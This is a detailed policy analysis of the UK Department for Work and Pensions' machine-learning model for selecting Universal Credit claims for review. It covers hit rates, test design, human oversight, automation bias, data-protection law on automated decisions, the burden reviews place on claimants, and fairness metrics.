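If a model raised the hit rate to 30%, finding the same 210,000 incorrect claims would take 700,000 reviews. The 30% figure is hypothetical, and DWP has published no result for the selection model. The number of people reviewed with no error found would fall from 790,000 to 490,000, sparing 300,000 people a review. At the average cost per review so far, DWP would also save about £93 million.

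The number of people a higher rate would spare from review depends heavily on the starting rate. At Couling's 28%, finding 210,000 incorrect claims takes 750,000 reviews, and a rise to 30% would spare only 50,000 people a review.

DWP could instead keep doing a million reviews with the better hit rate. It would find 300,000 incorrect claims, but 700,000 people would still go through a review that found nothing. This seems the more likely choice, given how far DWP is from its savings goal. Claimants with correct awards would benefit much less from the model than the first calculation suggests, unless DWP committed to doing fewer reviews.

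### What the Advances model achieved

The Advances model is the only machine learning model in live use for which DWP has published performance results. DWP found it about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control group. DWP estimates that the model saved £4.4 million from 2022-23 to 2024-25, but cannot say whether that exceeds the model's cost, because it does not separate spending on the model from its other spending on data analysis.

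The selection model has to beat the existing rules, which DWP says are already much better than random selection. If targeted reviews find errors in 20% of claims and random ones would find them in 8%, as DWP's 12-point advantage implies for 2024-25, the rules are 2.5 times as good as random selection. A model three times as good as random selection would raise the share of reviews that find an error from 20% to 24%, a useful improvement but a much smaller one than "three times better than random" suggests.

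Beating chance by a wide margin is also easier when the cases a model looks for are rare. If 1% of requests were fraudulent, a model could triple the hit rate by reaching 3%, and 97 out of 100 people it flagged would still be honest. If 24% of claims are incorrect, as in DWP's annual sample, a model would have to be right 72% of the time to triple the hit rate, and even a perfect model could do only about four times as well as chance.

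Couling told the Public Accounts Committee that he doubted whether machine learning could tackle fraud, because it relies on patterns and fraudsters tend not to follow obvious ones. He still expected DWP to deploy the models it had developed, including those for undeclared partners and self-employed earnings, and then see whether they were worth using on a larger scale. His doubt applies less to reviews because they also look for honest mistakes, such as forgetting to report a pay rise, and people who make these mistakes are not trying to avoid detection.

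The possible savings are also much larger for reviews. The Advances model stopped around 7,000 payments, averaging about £630 each. DWP counts a saving of about £4,800 for each incorrect claim found in a review. Over a million reviews, raising the share that find an incorrect claim by one percentage point would save around £48 million, more than ten times what the Advances model saved in three years. DWP therefore has good reason to test a selection model even if it expects only a small improvement.

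### What a sound test would compare

A sound live test would take three sets of claims from the same caseload in the same weeks. Staff would choose one set with the model's help, and DWP would select another using the existing rules and a third at random. Review agents would check all the claims in the same way, without knowing how DWP had selected them. Comparing the first two sets would show whether the model was worth adopting, and the random set would show how much more often each method found an incorrect payment than chance alone.

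The model and the rules will often pick the same claims, and reviewing those claims doesn't show which method is better. DWP would learn most from the claims that only one method picked, so it should record whether each method would have picked each claim in the test.

About 8,000 reviews for each method would give DWP an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between hit rates of 28% and 30%, by the usual statistical standard. The three sets together would need 24,000 reviews, about as many as DWP completed every seven working days in 2024-25. Measuring the value of errors would take more reviews, because a few very large overpayments can distort an average.

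DWP needs to measure both errors found and money saved, because the method that finds more errors may save less money. A model built to find a few very large overpayments might save more than the rules while sending more people with correct claims through a review.

Some reviews will end because the claimant stops replying or closes the claim. DWP should count these separately, since the agent has not established that anything was wrong. Before it sees the results, DWP should also decide how much the model must outperform the rules, so that Healey's promise to consider alternatives has a definite meaning.

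Underpayments also need a separate count, because the published hit rate combines them with overpayments and DWP's savings method gives no credit for finding them. Schofield told MPs that "not many" reviews now revealed an underpayment. If DWP trained the model to find overpayments, reviews could reveal even fewer underpayments while the hit rate and savings both improved. People who were receiving too little would then be less likely to get a review that could correct their payments.

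## What staff decide and what the law requires of them

DWP's assurance that staff make all the decisions covers at least four: whether to open a review, whether the claim is wrong, whether to suspend payment, and whether to recover money or refer the claimant for a fraud investigation. Press accounts of Healey's letter do not address each decision separately. Staff could have very little control over which claims are reviewed, even if they fully control the other three decisions.

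### The separate decisions in a review

Opening a review is the only step in which DWP acknowledges a role for the model. The assurance that IBTimes UK reported could mean that an official reads each file, or only that someone approves a list of several thousand claims. Two data protection assessments for the reviews, which DWP released under freedom of information law, do not show which is true. According to a thread on the welfare advice forum Rightsnet, *‘There will always be a human intervention’ ... in targeted case reviews*, DWP blacked out the whole of the relevant part of one assessment and left only the words "there will always be a human intervention" in the other. The thread does not mention machine learning, so both assessments may predate the selection model.

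One case suggests that nobody looks closely at a claim before its review starts. DWP's rule is to leave at least six months between reviews of the same person. Disability News Service reports that DWP broke this rule twice with Jane, the Bristol claimant it had wrongly advised about service charges. It began a second review less than three months after the first ended, and a third, in November 2026, less than six months after the second. Her GP had told DWP during the first review that she was a suicide risk. An official who opened her file before either later review could have seen both this warning and that the review was too soon. DWP has since told Jane that she will face no more reviews, so staff can evidently exempt someone, but only after she complained repeatedly. It is not known how DWP selected her.

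Staff have the clearest role in deciding whether a claim is wrong. A review agent asks for documents, compares them with what the claimant has declared and asks about anything that does not match. If the agent works for TP, a DWP official decides entitlement and may never have spoken to the claimant. It is unclear whether the agent or the official would see a risk score from the selection model.

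Healey's assurance implies that staff also decide on suspensions, but it leaves unclear how much freedom they have when a claimant misses a deadline for a good reason. A claimant who disagrees with a decision on entitlement can ask DWP to reconsider and then appeal to an independent tribunal. In Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist*, however, Jamie Thunder of the anti-poverty charity Z2K said that people cannot formally challenge a suspension because it is not a decision to close the claim. He had seen suspensions last for months while claimants were sending in evidence.

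DWP says it will recover overpayments and will seek a penalty or prosecution "where appropriate", according to *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the Child Poverty Action Group. This leaves DWP little to decide about the money once it has found an overpayment. The important judgement is whether to treat the overpayment as an honest mistake or as suspected fraud, which goes to the counter-fraud team.

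### Payments held while staff checked the flag

DWP used to put cases flagged by its Advances model on hold while officials investigated, even though advances are for people in urgent need. In January 2024, Neil Couling told MPs on the Work and Pensions Committee, "We used to suspend all the cases, and now we don't suspend." The BBC's *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out* reported that this was thought to be DWP's first public acknowledgement of the change.

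Couling said that DWP had acted on feedback from claimants and elected representatives. Staff could also investigate faster because they had cleared backlogs from the pandemic. DWP would now suspend a claim only if the claimant did not respond to investigators. At the time, DWP had never disclosed how many claims the model had flagged or how many suspensions had followed, so outsiders could not tell how many honest claimants had waited for their money.

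DWP's spokesperson said the department had always been consistent that "a member of staff will always make the final decision". That may well have been true during the suspensions. But suppose a caseworker cleared an honest applicant after three weeks. The decision would be correct, but the applicant would still have gone three weeks without money she urgently needed. That harm would come from DWP's rule for handling flagged cases, which DWP could change without altering the model or the caseworkers' role.

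DWP may not have ended the practice completely. According to its December 2025 description of the Advances model, payment of a flagged advance still pauses until a caseworker makes a decision. Couling may have meant that DWP no longer suspended a person's whole claim, or the pause may have become much shorter.

A review does not automatically stop anyone's payments, but failing to respond by the deadline can, which is the exception Couling described. Someone who does not respond because they are in hospital or too frightened to open the message may still have a correct claim. Michael Clarke of the charity Turn2us welcomed the 2024 change but told Big Issue that he was still concerned about the pressure on claimants to engage quickly with investigators.

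### The rules on automated decisions

Until recently, UK data protection law generally prohibited important decisions made by a computer alone, with narrow exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now permits most of them if the organisation provides safeguards. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

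The rules apply only to a "significant decision" taken with "no meaningful human involvement". A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on a person or "a similarly significant effect". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone or predict things such as their behaviour or reliability. Scoring how likely a person's claim is to be wrong would almost certainly be profiling.

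If both conditions are met, the organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. If the decision also uses sensitive data, such as health information, DWP would need either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a law that requires or authorises the decision. Many Universal Credit records contain health information, so this extra requirement could apply if the selection model uses it.

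Parallel rules for law enforcement apply only to decisions with adverse effects. They let an authority withhold the safeguards when necessary to avoid prejudicing an investigation, provided that a human promptly reconsiders the decision. DWP distinguishes Targeted Case Reviews from fraud investigations, so the general rules probably govern selection for review. The law enforcement rules might apply after a referral to the counter-fraud team.

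Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement or a similarly significant effect. A government could try to use such regulations to keep selection for benefit reviews outside the rules.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published its draft interpretation on 31 March 2026 in guidance that includes *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The UK GDPR is the country's main data protection law, and ADM means automated decision-making. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) describes the draft as non-binding and says responses were due by 29 May. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, under regulations that another law firm, Burges Salmon (2026), said would come into force on 12 May. On 13 November, five days before the Independent's story, the ICO still described its guidance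 on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

Under the ICO's draft guidance, the person involved must consider every decision before it affects anyone. They must look at the relevant data, understand the system's limitations and have the authority to change the outcome. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some decisions unchecked. Having designed the system is not enough either. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the person was involved.

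At the programme's full scale, staff would probably decide only how many high-scoring claims to send for review, in which case selection would fail this test. Selection in a small live trial might pass if officials read each file before sending the claim for review. Even if selection fails, the rules apply only if choosing someone for a review is a significant decision.

### Whether selection is a significant decision

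DWP has a reasonable argument that selecting a claim for review is not a legally significant decision. Selection does not change what anyone is entitled to or how much they receive. Most reviews find nothing wrong, and some find that DWP has been paying too little. The ICO's examples of legal effects include refusing a benefit and imposing a fine, which are much more like the decisions made at the end of a review. DWP also selects some claims at random, and those claimants have to send in the same documents.

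DWP could argue that its review agents play the same role as the manager in one of the ICO's examples of meaningful human involvement. In that example, an employer's clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. However, nothing happens to the employee until the manager has looked at the data, whereas a claimant has to gather evidence before the agent can decide anything.

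The opposing argument starts from the ICO's broad definition of "decision", which includes a conclusion that may influence what an organisation does next. A system makes its own decision when it evaluates a person's information and assesses their risk, but not when it applies a simple rule set by a human. On this reading, DWP's move from fixed rules to a model could make selection subject to the law for the first time, even if the same people ended up under review.

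Other examples show that a preliminary step can count as automated decision-making. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) describes a hospital system that predicts how urgent each patient's condition is and sorts patients accordingly. The ICO treats this as automated decision-making if no human is meaningfully involved, even though clinicians will treat the patients later. The law firm Edwin Coe calls software that screens CVs a textbook example, even though an employer may interview the candidates who get through. Neither comparison is exact. A rejected candidate loses the chance of a job, whereas a claimant under review keeps the award unless something goes wrong.

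A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice also offers some support. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The ruling interpreted the EU's version of the older law, and UK courts may take account of it but do not have to follow it.

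The strongest point against DWP is that the effect of a decision depends on the person. In its draft, the ICO recognises that a decision with little impact on most people may be significant for someone at risk, and it lists health, finances and access to benefits among the things to consider. The ICO says that an organisation that cannot confidently identify the people who will suffer serious effects should apply the safeguards to everyone. A review may be a minor nuisance for a claimant who simply uploads a bank statement, but it was plainly more than that for Jane, whose review DWP restarted despite a warning from her GP.

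The draft therefore supports treating selection as significant, though a court could disagree. If selection is significant, DWP could still use the model, but it would have to give claimants information about their selection and a way to contest it. That would be awkward because DWP keeps its selection criteria secret.

Andrew Western told Parliament on 9 February 2026 that DWP informs people when it may have made an automated decision about them and explains how to ask for a human review. If claimants in the live test have received no such notice, DWP presumably believes that selecting claims for review falls outside the rules on automated decisions, either because staff are involved enough or because the effects are too small. DWP should say which reason applies, because evidence that staff check every selection would support only the first.

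### Automation bias

Even when a person looks at the case, they may give too much weight to the computer's suggestion, which researchers call automation bias. For example, if a claimant says that an unexplained £600 deposit in her bank statement was her sister repaying a loan, an agent who has seen a high risk score may disbelieve her without asking for more evidence. The bias can also make agents miss other problems. If the model has suggested an undeclared partner, an agent may concentrate on that and not notice that the claimant is receiving too little for housing.

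Three experiments in the Netherlands found that people followed an algorithm's prediction no more than a human expert's. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked participants to make a fictional decision about teachers' contracts with the help of one of these predictions. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. The third took place soon after a scandal over the Dutch authorities' use of an algorithm, which may have made the civil servants more cautious. Participants may also have trusted both kinds of advice too much, which the comparison could not detect.

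*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines real decisions by staff on a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Some scores were wrong because of a technical fault. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation in those cases, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

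The hotline staff had other information, including what the caller had told them, so they had some basis for doubting a wrong score. A review agent with a claimant's bank statements and tenancy agreement is in a similar position, but an official who approves a list of high-scoring claims without opening the files lacks this kind of information. These studies therefore give some reason to trust staff to catch a wrong score at the end of a review, but very little reason to trust them to catch one when claims are selected.

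More recent British evidence about human checks comes from the ICO, which examined recruitment practices at 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to an article on the legal site Chambers. Reed Smith reports that many organisations claimed to have human review, but that it was often "inconsistent, superficial or unevenly applied". This shows that an organisation can sincerely describe a process as human-led when the computer is making many of the decisions. The findings may not apply to DWP's agents, because employers sifting job applications have different duties and pressures.

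Organisations' own reports are much more positive. In a government survey of organisations using AI, cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% said they checked automated outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. The ICO also notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" rather than automated decision-making. DWP describes the selection model similarly, but neither label establishes what staff actually do.

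### How to tell whether staff use their judgement

DWP could start by publishing how often staff reject the model's suggestions. It would need separate figures for claims that officials remove before a review starts and claims that agents find correct afterwards. Only the first would show whether a human controls selection. Staff rejected roughly 7,000 advance requests that the Advances model had flagged, but calculating how often they disagreed with that model also requires the total number it flagged.

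DWP has a figure for how often staff correct at least one other tool. Since July 2020 it has used software to match the medical conditions that people enter in claims for Employment and Support Allowance, another benefit, to its own list. DWP slides published by UKAuthority put the software's accuracy at 35%, so agents corrected 65% of cases by hand. GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions* reports that DWP insists agents do not simply accept the result. The correction rate supports this, but it also shows that the software was poor. A low rejection rate is just as ambiguous, because it could mean an accurate model or inattentive staff.

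DWP could learn more from an experiment that showed the risk score to a random half of its agents and hid it from the others. Experienced staff would then recheck a sample of claims from both groups without seeing any scores. If agents who saw the scores were more likely to judge a correct claim to be incorrect, DWP would know that the scores were biasing them. If they found more genuine errors, the scores would be helping.

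Whether staff should see why the model picked a claim is harder to settle. DWP hides the Advances model's scores from caseworkers, but someone who cannot see why a claim was picked cannot tell whether there was a good reason to pick it. DWP could avoid this problem by having one official see the score and the main facts behind it, then decide whether a review is justified. A different person would carry out the review without seeing the score or those facts.

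Staff have less time when selecting claims than when reviewing them. Agents complete about one review a day, which should leave time for judgement in most cases. At the 2024-25 rate of 3,700 reviews per working day, a ten-minute check of each claim before its review would take about 617 hours a day. Allowing for leave and training, this would require roughly 100 full-time staff, less than 2% of the number of review agents. In those ten minutes, staff could check when the last review ended, whether a doctor had warned DWP about the claimant's health, and whether DWP already held information that explained whatever had raised the score.

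## What a review asks of claimants and how it affects them

A Targeted Case Review begins with a message in the claimant's online journal, where Universal Credit claimants and staff write to each other. In *Universal Credit Review*, on a forum run by the disability charity Scope, charlie72 copied out a message arranging a call from an agent between 12:30 and 12:45 on 24 July 2025. DWP wrote that it was making sure the payments were correct and that the claimant would need to send information. It gave no reason for the review and did not list the documents it wanted.

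DWP reviews only people who have received Universal Credit for at least six months, according to the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG). The average review takes six to eight weeks, according to Sight Advice FAQ's *What is a Universal Credit Claim Review?*, a guide for people with sight loss. An agent who completes about one review a day would therefore have 30 to 40 open at once, so a claimant with an urgent question may have to wait for an answer.

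### The documents and the phone call

DWP asks for proof of identity and bank statements, as its public guide, *If your Universal Credit is reviewed*, explains. Several people on Scope's forum mention a request for four months of statements. The agent may also ask for other evidence, and NCC Housing's *Universal Credit claimant review* includes housing costs, earnings, self-employment, savings, childcare and student finance in its list. Most of these affect the amount of the award. For example, a tenancy agreement shows the rent that DWP is helping to pay, and business records show whether a self-employed claimant has declared the right income.

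Bank statements let an agent check many things at once, such as wages, savings and regular transfers from someone who might be a partner. They can also show payments to a counsellor, donations to a mosque and the names of friends who have lent money. Claimants cannot black out these entries, because DWP requires unedited documents. In a 2023 freedom of information response cited by CPAG, DWP acknowledged that the reviews would involve especially sensitive data, which can include data about health or racial origin.

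DWP has good reason to insist on complete bank statements, since a claimant with £20,000 in a second account could otherwise delete the transfers to it. But a claimant whose only mistake was an out-of-date rent figure has to disclose just as much as someone with hidden savings.

The claimant then has a phone appointment, in which the agent discusses the claim and asks about anything that doesn't match. DWP tells claimants to contact the agent if they need help with the evidence or the review. PublicTechnology reported that DWP is also putting £15 million into an improved digital service to support the reviews. That might make it easier to send documents, but it would not help people who find the phone call the hardest part.

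According to CPAG's *Reverification of universal credit awards*, regulations 37 and 38 of the Claims and Payments Regulations 2013 give DWP the legal power to ask for all this. DWP can use the power to check the award of anyone currently entitled to Universal Credit. It does not need to suspect a mistake first, so it can check claims picked at random as well as those picked by a rule or a model.

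### What happens if a claimant does not respond

According to its public guide, DWP stops payments during a review only if the claimant does not send the documents, misses the phone appointment or turns out not to be eligible. Before DWP can end an award because evidence is missing, it must tell the claimant exactly what it needs, allow at least 14 days and explain that they can ask for longer. A general message like the one posted on Scope's forum would not meet that standard unless a more specific request followed.

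Under the staff instructions in DWP's *Suspending Universal Credit*, DWP suspends payment if entitlement is in doubt and the evidence has not arrived after 14 days. It must then explain the suspension in the claimant's journal, list what it still needs and give the claimant at least another 14 days. After a calendar month without a response, it can close the claim from the date of the suspension.

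If DWP asks for bank statements on 1 June and hears nothing, it could suspend payment on 15 June and close the claim on 15 July, about six weeks after the request. CPAG's *Fixing UC* (2026) estimates that a single person over 25 receives about £5,100 a year in Universal Credit, so a missed monthly payment would cost her around £425. If she were in hospital throughout, her claim could be closed even though every payment had been correct.

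The closure of a claim in this way takes effect only from the date of the suspension, so earlier payments do not automatically become a debt. To recover them, DWP has to show that the claimant was not entitled to them.

Claimants have no right to appeal against a suspension, so their only legal remedy is judicial review, in which a court decides whether DWP acted lawfully. This is hard to arrange for someone who has just lost her income, and she will probably need help from a lawyer or an advice charity.

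An earlier DWP exercise shows how badly suspensions can go wrong. The Risk Review Team, set up in 2020, dealt with claims that DWP considered a high fraud risk. *Risky business* (Stevens, 2022) reported that the team had suspended 174,000 claims by February 2022 and lifted only 5,346 of the suspensions. Many of the remaining claims may have been fraudulent, so the totals do not show how many honest people lost money. One CPAG client waited six weeks after her suspension before anyone asked her for information, which she sent within days. Six months later, DWP was still withholding her money, although she had asked for updates more than 30 times and involved her MP.

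Targeted Case Reviews work differently, since agents normally ask for evidence before suspending a benefit. The comparison is still useful because DWP already had rules that should have helped her. Its guidance said staff should not suspend a benefit if this would cause hardship, and should reconsider each suspension within a month.

### The decision, the debt and the right to appeal

If the review finds no mistake, the award stays the same. Otherwise DWP corrects it, and may also change what it decided about earlier months. By law, it can either "revise" a decision, which normally changes it from the original date, or "supersede" it with a new decision that usually applies from a later date, such as the month when a partner moved in. The choice between them can make a difference of thousands of pounds to a claimant who has been on Universal Credit for years.

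CPAG argues that DWP's blanket policy of correcting claims retrospectively could be unlawful, because DWP needs a specific legal ground for each revision. For example, a claimant who has lost her 2022 tenancy agreement may still have been paying rent then. DWP took the same approach when it rechecked 900,000 awards made under relaxed checks during the pandemic. CPAG knows of claimants who successfully challenged decisions apparently based on that policy, and DWP did not take those cases to a higher tribunal. These cases do not show how often DWP makes the same mistake in Targeted Case Reviews, but they give claimants good reason to check the dates in any decision that creates a debt.

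DWP can recover overpaid Universal Credit under section 71ZB of the Social Security Administration Act 1992. It usually collects the money by reducing later payments. Since April 2025 it has normally limited total deductions to 15% of the standard allowance, or about £64 a month for a single person over 25.

DWP should pay arrears to a claimant who has been underpaid if it had the right information and made a mistake. But if she never told DWP about something that would have raised her award, she is not eligible for the increase until DWP has the correct information, according to DWP's *Unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system*. A mother who forgot to declare childcare costs for a year might therefore get more from now on but little or nothing for the past. If she had been overpaid for that year instead, DWP could recover the full amount.

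A claimant who disagrees with the decision must first ask DWP to look at it again, normally within a month. This is called mandatory reconsideration. If DWP does not change the decision, she can appeal to an independent tribunal. CPAG complained in March 2026 that Universal Credit accounts have no dedicated way to request a reconsideration. CPAG's *You reap what you code* (2023) argues that people also need to know how DWP applied the rules in their case before they can challenge a decision effectively. In a review, that means seeing the total debt, the months DWP recalculated and the facts it relied on.

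### DWP's case for the reviews

In a May 2025 press release, DWP said that the reviews "are not fraud investigations and are not designed to detect attempts to deceive". It described them as a way to correct for changes that claimants have not reported, find underpayments and stop debts from growing. It also said that agents had pointed some people to other kinds of support.

A strong argument for reviews is that they can stop a claimant's debt from growing. Suppose a claimant's rent falls and she doesn't tell DWP, which then overpays her by £150 a month. If a review finds this after eight months, she owes £1,200 and can repay it in about 19 months at £64 a month. If nobody notices for three years, she owes £5,400 and repayment takes about seven years. She would be much better off with the early review, even if it was unpleasant.

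Only people whose awards are too high benefit in this way. The programme's overall hit rate was 21%, so about four in five people reviewed up to March 2025 had no error to correct. A few may value the reassurance, but most have just done unpaid administrative work. If a review takes a claimant three hours, a million reviews take three million hours, and DWP does not count that time in its estimates of the programme's cost.

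The evidence on underpayments is weaker. Andrew Western, then the minister responsible, said the programme was vital partly because it ensures that underpaid people get the money they are entitled to. The press release gives a total for savings but none for money restored to claimants. DWP could publish how many awards rose after a review, and by how much on average.

The assurance about fraud is accurate but incomplete, because an agent who suspects fraud can refer the claim to the counter-fraud team. DWP has reason to explain this carefully, because it found in research on messages to claimants that warnings about penalties often provoked fear. Some people responded because they wanted to be honest, while others did not feel encouraged to think about the information calmly. That research was not about Targeted Case Reviews, but a frightened claimant may put off opening a message with a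 14-day deadline. DWP could write in its first message that the claimant is not under investigation and explain when a review can lead to one.

### Confusion, intrusion and stress

The main research on how claimants experience the reviews comes from York Law School. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) describe *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* as the first empirical study of the programme. They traced how the programme expanded, set out the law and procedures, and interviewed 22 people who had been through a review. They conclude that the findings raise "significant questions" about how DWP can keep the process fair, and they are particularly concerned because similar programmes abroad have led to systemic failures.

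The other study, *Millions Reviewed* (September 2026), reports on the two-year project by the university's Administrative Fairness Lab and the Welfare Benefits Unit. The project examined how the reviews were rolled out and how claimants experienced them. The report's stated aim is to make the process fairer across the UK. The Legal Education Foundation, a charity, funded the work. The partners also produced a video and guides for advisers to share with clients. Both studies come from the same law school and may draw on some of the same interviews, so when they agree on a point, that should not count as two independent findings.

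Interviews are good at uncovering problems that DWP's statistics leave out. If one in ten reviewed claimants had a particular difficulty, a random group of 22 would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. But a group that small cannot show how common the difficulty is. If 11 of the 22 mentioned it, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The people who agree to an interview may also not be typical. Those with a grievance may be keener to take part, and those who found the review traumatic may not want to talk about it.

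DWP could get much better figures because it knows who it has reviewed. If 1,000 of these people, chosen at random, answered a short survey, DWP could estimate the share who found the review distressing to within about three percentage points. The survey would need to include people whose claims had closed, since some may have given up their claims because of the review.

Online posts give a more direct but less reliable picture, because they come from people worried enough to ask for help and nobody has checked their accounts. In *Universal Credit claim review*, a post on Scope's forum, ThePurpleKing described being anxious about the deadline and the forms, and wrote that it "feels like an interrogation". This claimant had reported a new job and salary long before and could not see why DWP wanted such detailed information. The complaint is partly about privacy, but an explanation might have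 made the request easier to accept.

Advisers can also be unsure why a claim is being reviewed. On Rightsnet, the forum for welfare advisers, Evenson asked in *UC Reviews* whether DWP carried out random checks or usually had a specific reason. His client had been on Universal Credit for years without problems and had received only a brief message that DWP was reviewing his claim. Clients are unlikely to know whether they are under suspicion if their advisers cannot tell.

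The review goes by several names, so a claimant who searches for the wrong one could easily end up with advice about a different process. DWP calls the programme Targeted Case Review, but its messages to claimants refer to a Universal Credit review. Turn2us' *Managing your Universal Credit (UC) claim*, a guide last checked in February 2026, calls the reviews "Automated claimant reviews", although staff carry them out. Someone on Scope's forum told ThePurpleKing that the reviews were compliance checks. Turn2us does tell readers that being selected does not mean they have done anything wrong, a reassurance missing from the message on Scope's forum.

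### Repeated reviews and the Bristol case

A correct claim can become incorrect later, so DWP has a legitimate reason to review some people more than once. In the Scope forum thread *Universal Credit Bank Reviews*, one claimant describes sending identity documents and five months of bank statements one year and being asked for four months of statements the next. DWP publishes total numbers of reviews but not the number of people reviewed more than once, so it is not clear how common this is.

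The case of Jane, the Bristol claimant whose GP had warned DWP that she was a suicide risk, is better documented. Disability News Service reports that her first review ran from August 2024 to July 2025, far longer than the six-to-eight-week average. DWP apologised for breaking its six-month rule with the second review, but restarted that review in March 2026 and finished it on 20 May. The third began on 12 November, eight days before six months had passed.

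The Independent Case Examiner has upheld two of her complaints. The first was about the wrong advice on service charges. In the second, the examiner found that DWP had failed to act on her repeated requests to speak to its welfare team, and recommended an apology and a £100 payment. DWP accepted the findings and apologised for her distress. On the day of the second decision, it also told her she would face no more reviews.

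There is no evidence that the selection model played any part in Jane's reviews. The first review was already under way in December 2024, when Western denied that DWP used risk scoring to select cases.

The six-month rule would have done little to protect Jane even if DWP had followed it. If DWP had waited another eight days in November, the third review would have met the rule, but she would still have faced it despite her GP's warnings. A minimum gap prevents back-to-back reviews, but a claimant known to be at risk also needs a person to decide whether a review is worth the likely harm and how to carry it out safely.

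The examiner found that DWP had failed Jane in basic ways. She had told DWP what help she needed, and nobody arranged it. The examiner's findings are stronger evidence than a claimant's account alone, but one case cannot show how often DWP fails people in this way.

### Support for vulnerable claimants

According to CPAG, DWP says its agents "work closely with vulnerable customers to support them through the process". The staff guidance in DWP's *Universal Credit Claim Review* makes agents responsible for helping people upload evidence. Agents should send a claimant to a jobcentre only to verify identity. Some claimants go to a jobcentre for help anyway, and the guidance suggests that staff there remind them to look at their to-do list and check their account regularly.

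That advice is sensible for someone who has lost track of the requests, but much less useful for someone who is too ill to open the account or who dreads every new message. Such a person may need a longer deadline, a named member of staff or permission for a relative to deal with the review. DWP can already allow more than 14 days for evidence, so a longer deadline would not require a change in the law.

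MPs on the Work and Pensions Committee made 21 recommendations in a report on safeguarding vulnerable claimants, and the government accepted four. The committee returned to the subject in June 2026, taking evidence from welfare advisers, safeguarding specialists and disabled people's organisations, according to a transcript published by UK Parliament. The inquiry covers much more than Targeted Case Reviews, but its concerns apply to them too. A review sets deadlines, requires a phone call and puts a person's income at risk, all of which can be especially hard for someone in a mental health crisis.

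DWP could exempt more people, as it eventually exempted Jane. But vulnerable claimants can be underpaid or build up debts like anyone else, and a permanent exemption would leave those errors in place. For many of them, a slower review with proper support would be better than none. Before DWP sends the first message, a member of staff should decide which option to use, based on what is likely to harm that person.

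### How a selection model could change the burden

A more accurate selection model could spare some people with correct claims a review and make other reviews less intrusive. If the model could predict that a claim probably had the wrong housing costs, the agent could ask for a tenancy agreement first and request bank statements only if the answer raised further questions. But DWP has recently moved towards fuller reviews, so it would be more likely to use a good prediction to decide whom to review than to ask people for less.

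A more accurate model could also choose the same people again and again. For example, a model might give a high score to a self-employed man who has reported no change in his circumstances for a year. If a review finds that his claim is correct and his circumstances stay the same, a model that ignores the result will give him the same high score again. If each review takes two months and DWP waits six months between them, he could go through three reviews in two years and spend a quarter of that time under review.

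DWP could reduce this risk by giving the model the date and result of each claimant's last review. Suppose 2% of correct claims like his become incorrect each month. The chance that his claim is wrong would be about 11% six months after a clean review and about 22% after a year. If DWP reviewed claims with a risk above 20%, he would have at least 11 months between reviews instead of six. A record of several clean reviews should lower his score further, because it suggests he is careful about reporting changes.

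One argument against giving too much weight to a clean result is that the agent may have missed something, and claimants who knew that DWP would not review them again for two years could take advantage of that gap. Occasionally selecting claimants at random would deal with both problems without constantly reviewing the same careful people. DWP has not said whether the selection model takes earlier reviews into account.

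The model may also choose people for whom a review is unusually harmful, because a risk score measures only the chance of an error, not the effect of the check on the person. Two claimants might each have a 25% chance of being overpaid. One can send her documents from her phone in twenty minutes, while the other has recently left hospital after a breakdown. Even if the model estimated both risks accurately, their scores would give DWP no reason to treat them differently.

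Both problems could go unnoticed if the hit rate rose, because reviews might find more errors overall while a small group of people with correct claims went through them repeatedly. To find out, DWP would need to count how many people the test had selected for a second or third review, how many of those had no errors found last time, and how many had a health warning on file.

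## Whether the model could single out some groups unfairly

DWP has published no fairness results for the selection model. When Ben Spencer asked for referral rates by protected characteristic in October 2026, Lilian Greenwood gave no fairness results. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the Advances model. DWP has analysed that model's effects on different groups more than once.

The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch has also obtained DWP's internal analyses of several pilot tools, and the selection model may well have been developed from one of these. Its announcement, *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, reports disparities by age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness across the Advances model and the pilots. But it does not give their size or direction, and a fair model can still produce some disparities.

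### Three ways to compare two groups

In an invented example, groups A and B each have 10,000 claims, 2,000 of which are incorrect. A model flags 1,000 claims from group A for review, of which 500 are incorrect, and 1,500 from group B, of which 600 are incorrect.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims flagged | 500 | 600 |
| Correct claims flagged | 500 | 900 |
| Referral rate (share of all claims flagged) | 10% | 15% |
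| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 40% |
| Share of correct claims wrongly flagged | 6.25% | 11.25% |

Group B does worse on all three percentages. People with correct claims are nearly twice as likely to be reviewed if they are in group B as if they are in group A. Both groups have the same number of incorrect claims, so the model is over-referring group B, meaning it sends the group's claims for review more often than the errors found among them justify.

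The referral rate alone could not have shown this. Suppose instead that group B has 3,000 incorrect claims, 50% more than group A, and that 750 of its 1,500 flags are right. The referral rates are still 10% and 15%, but group B's is now higher because more of its claims are incorrect. In both groups, half the flags are right and the model catches a quarter of the incorrect claims.

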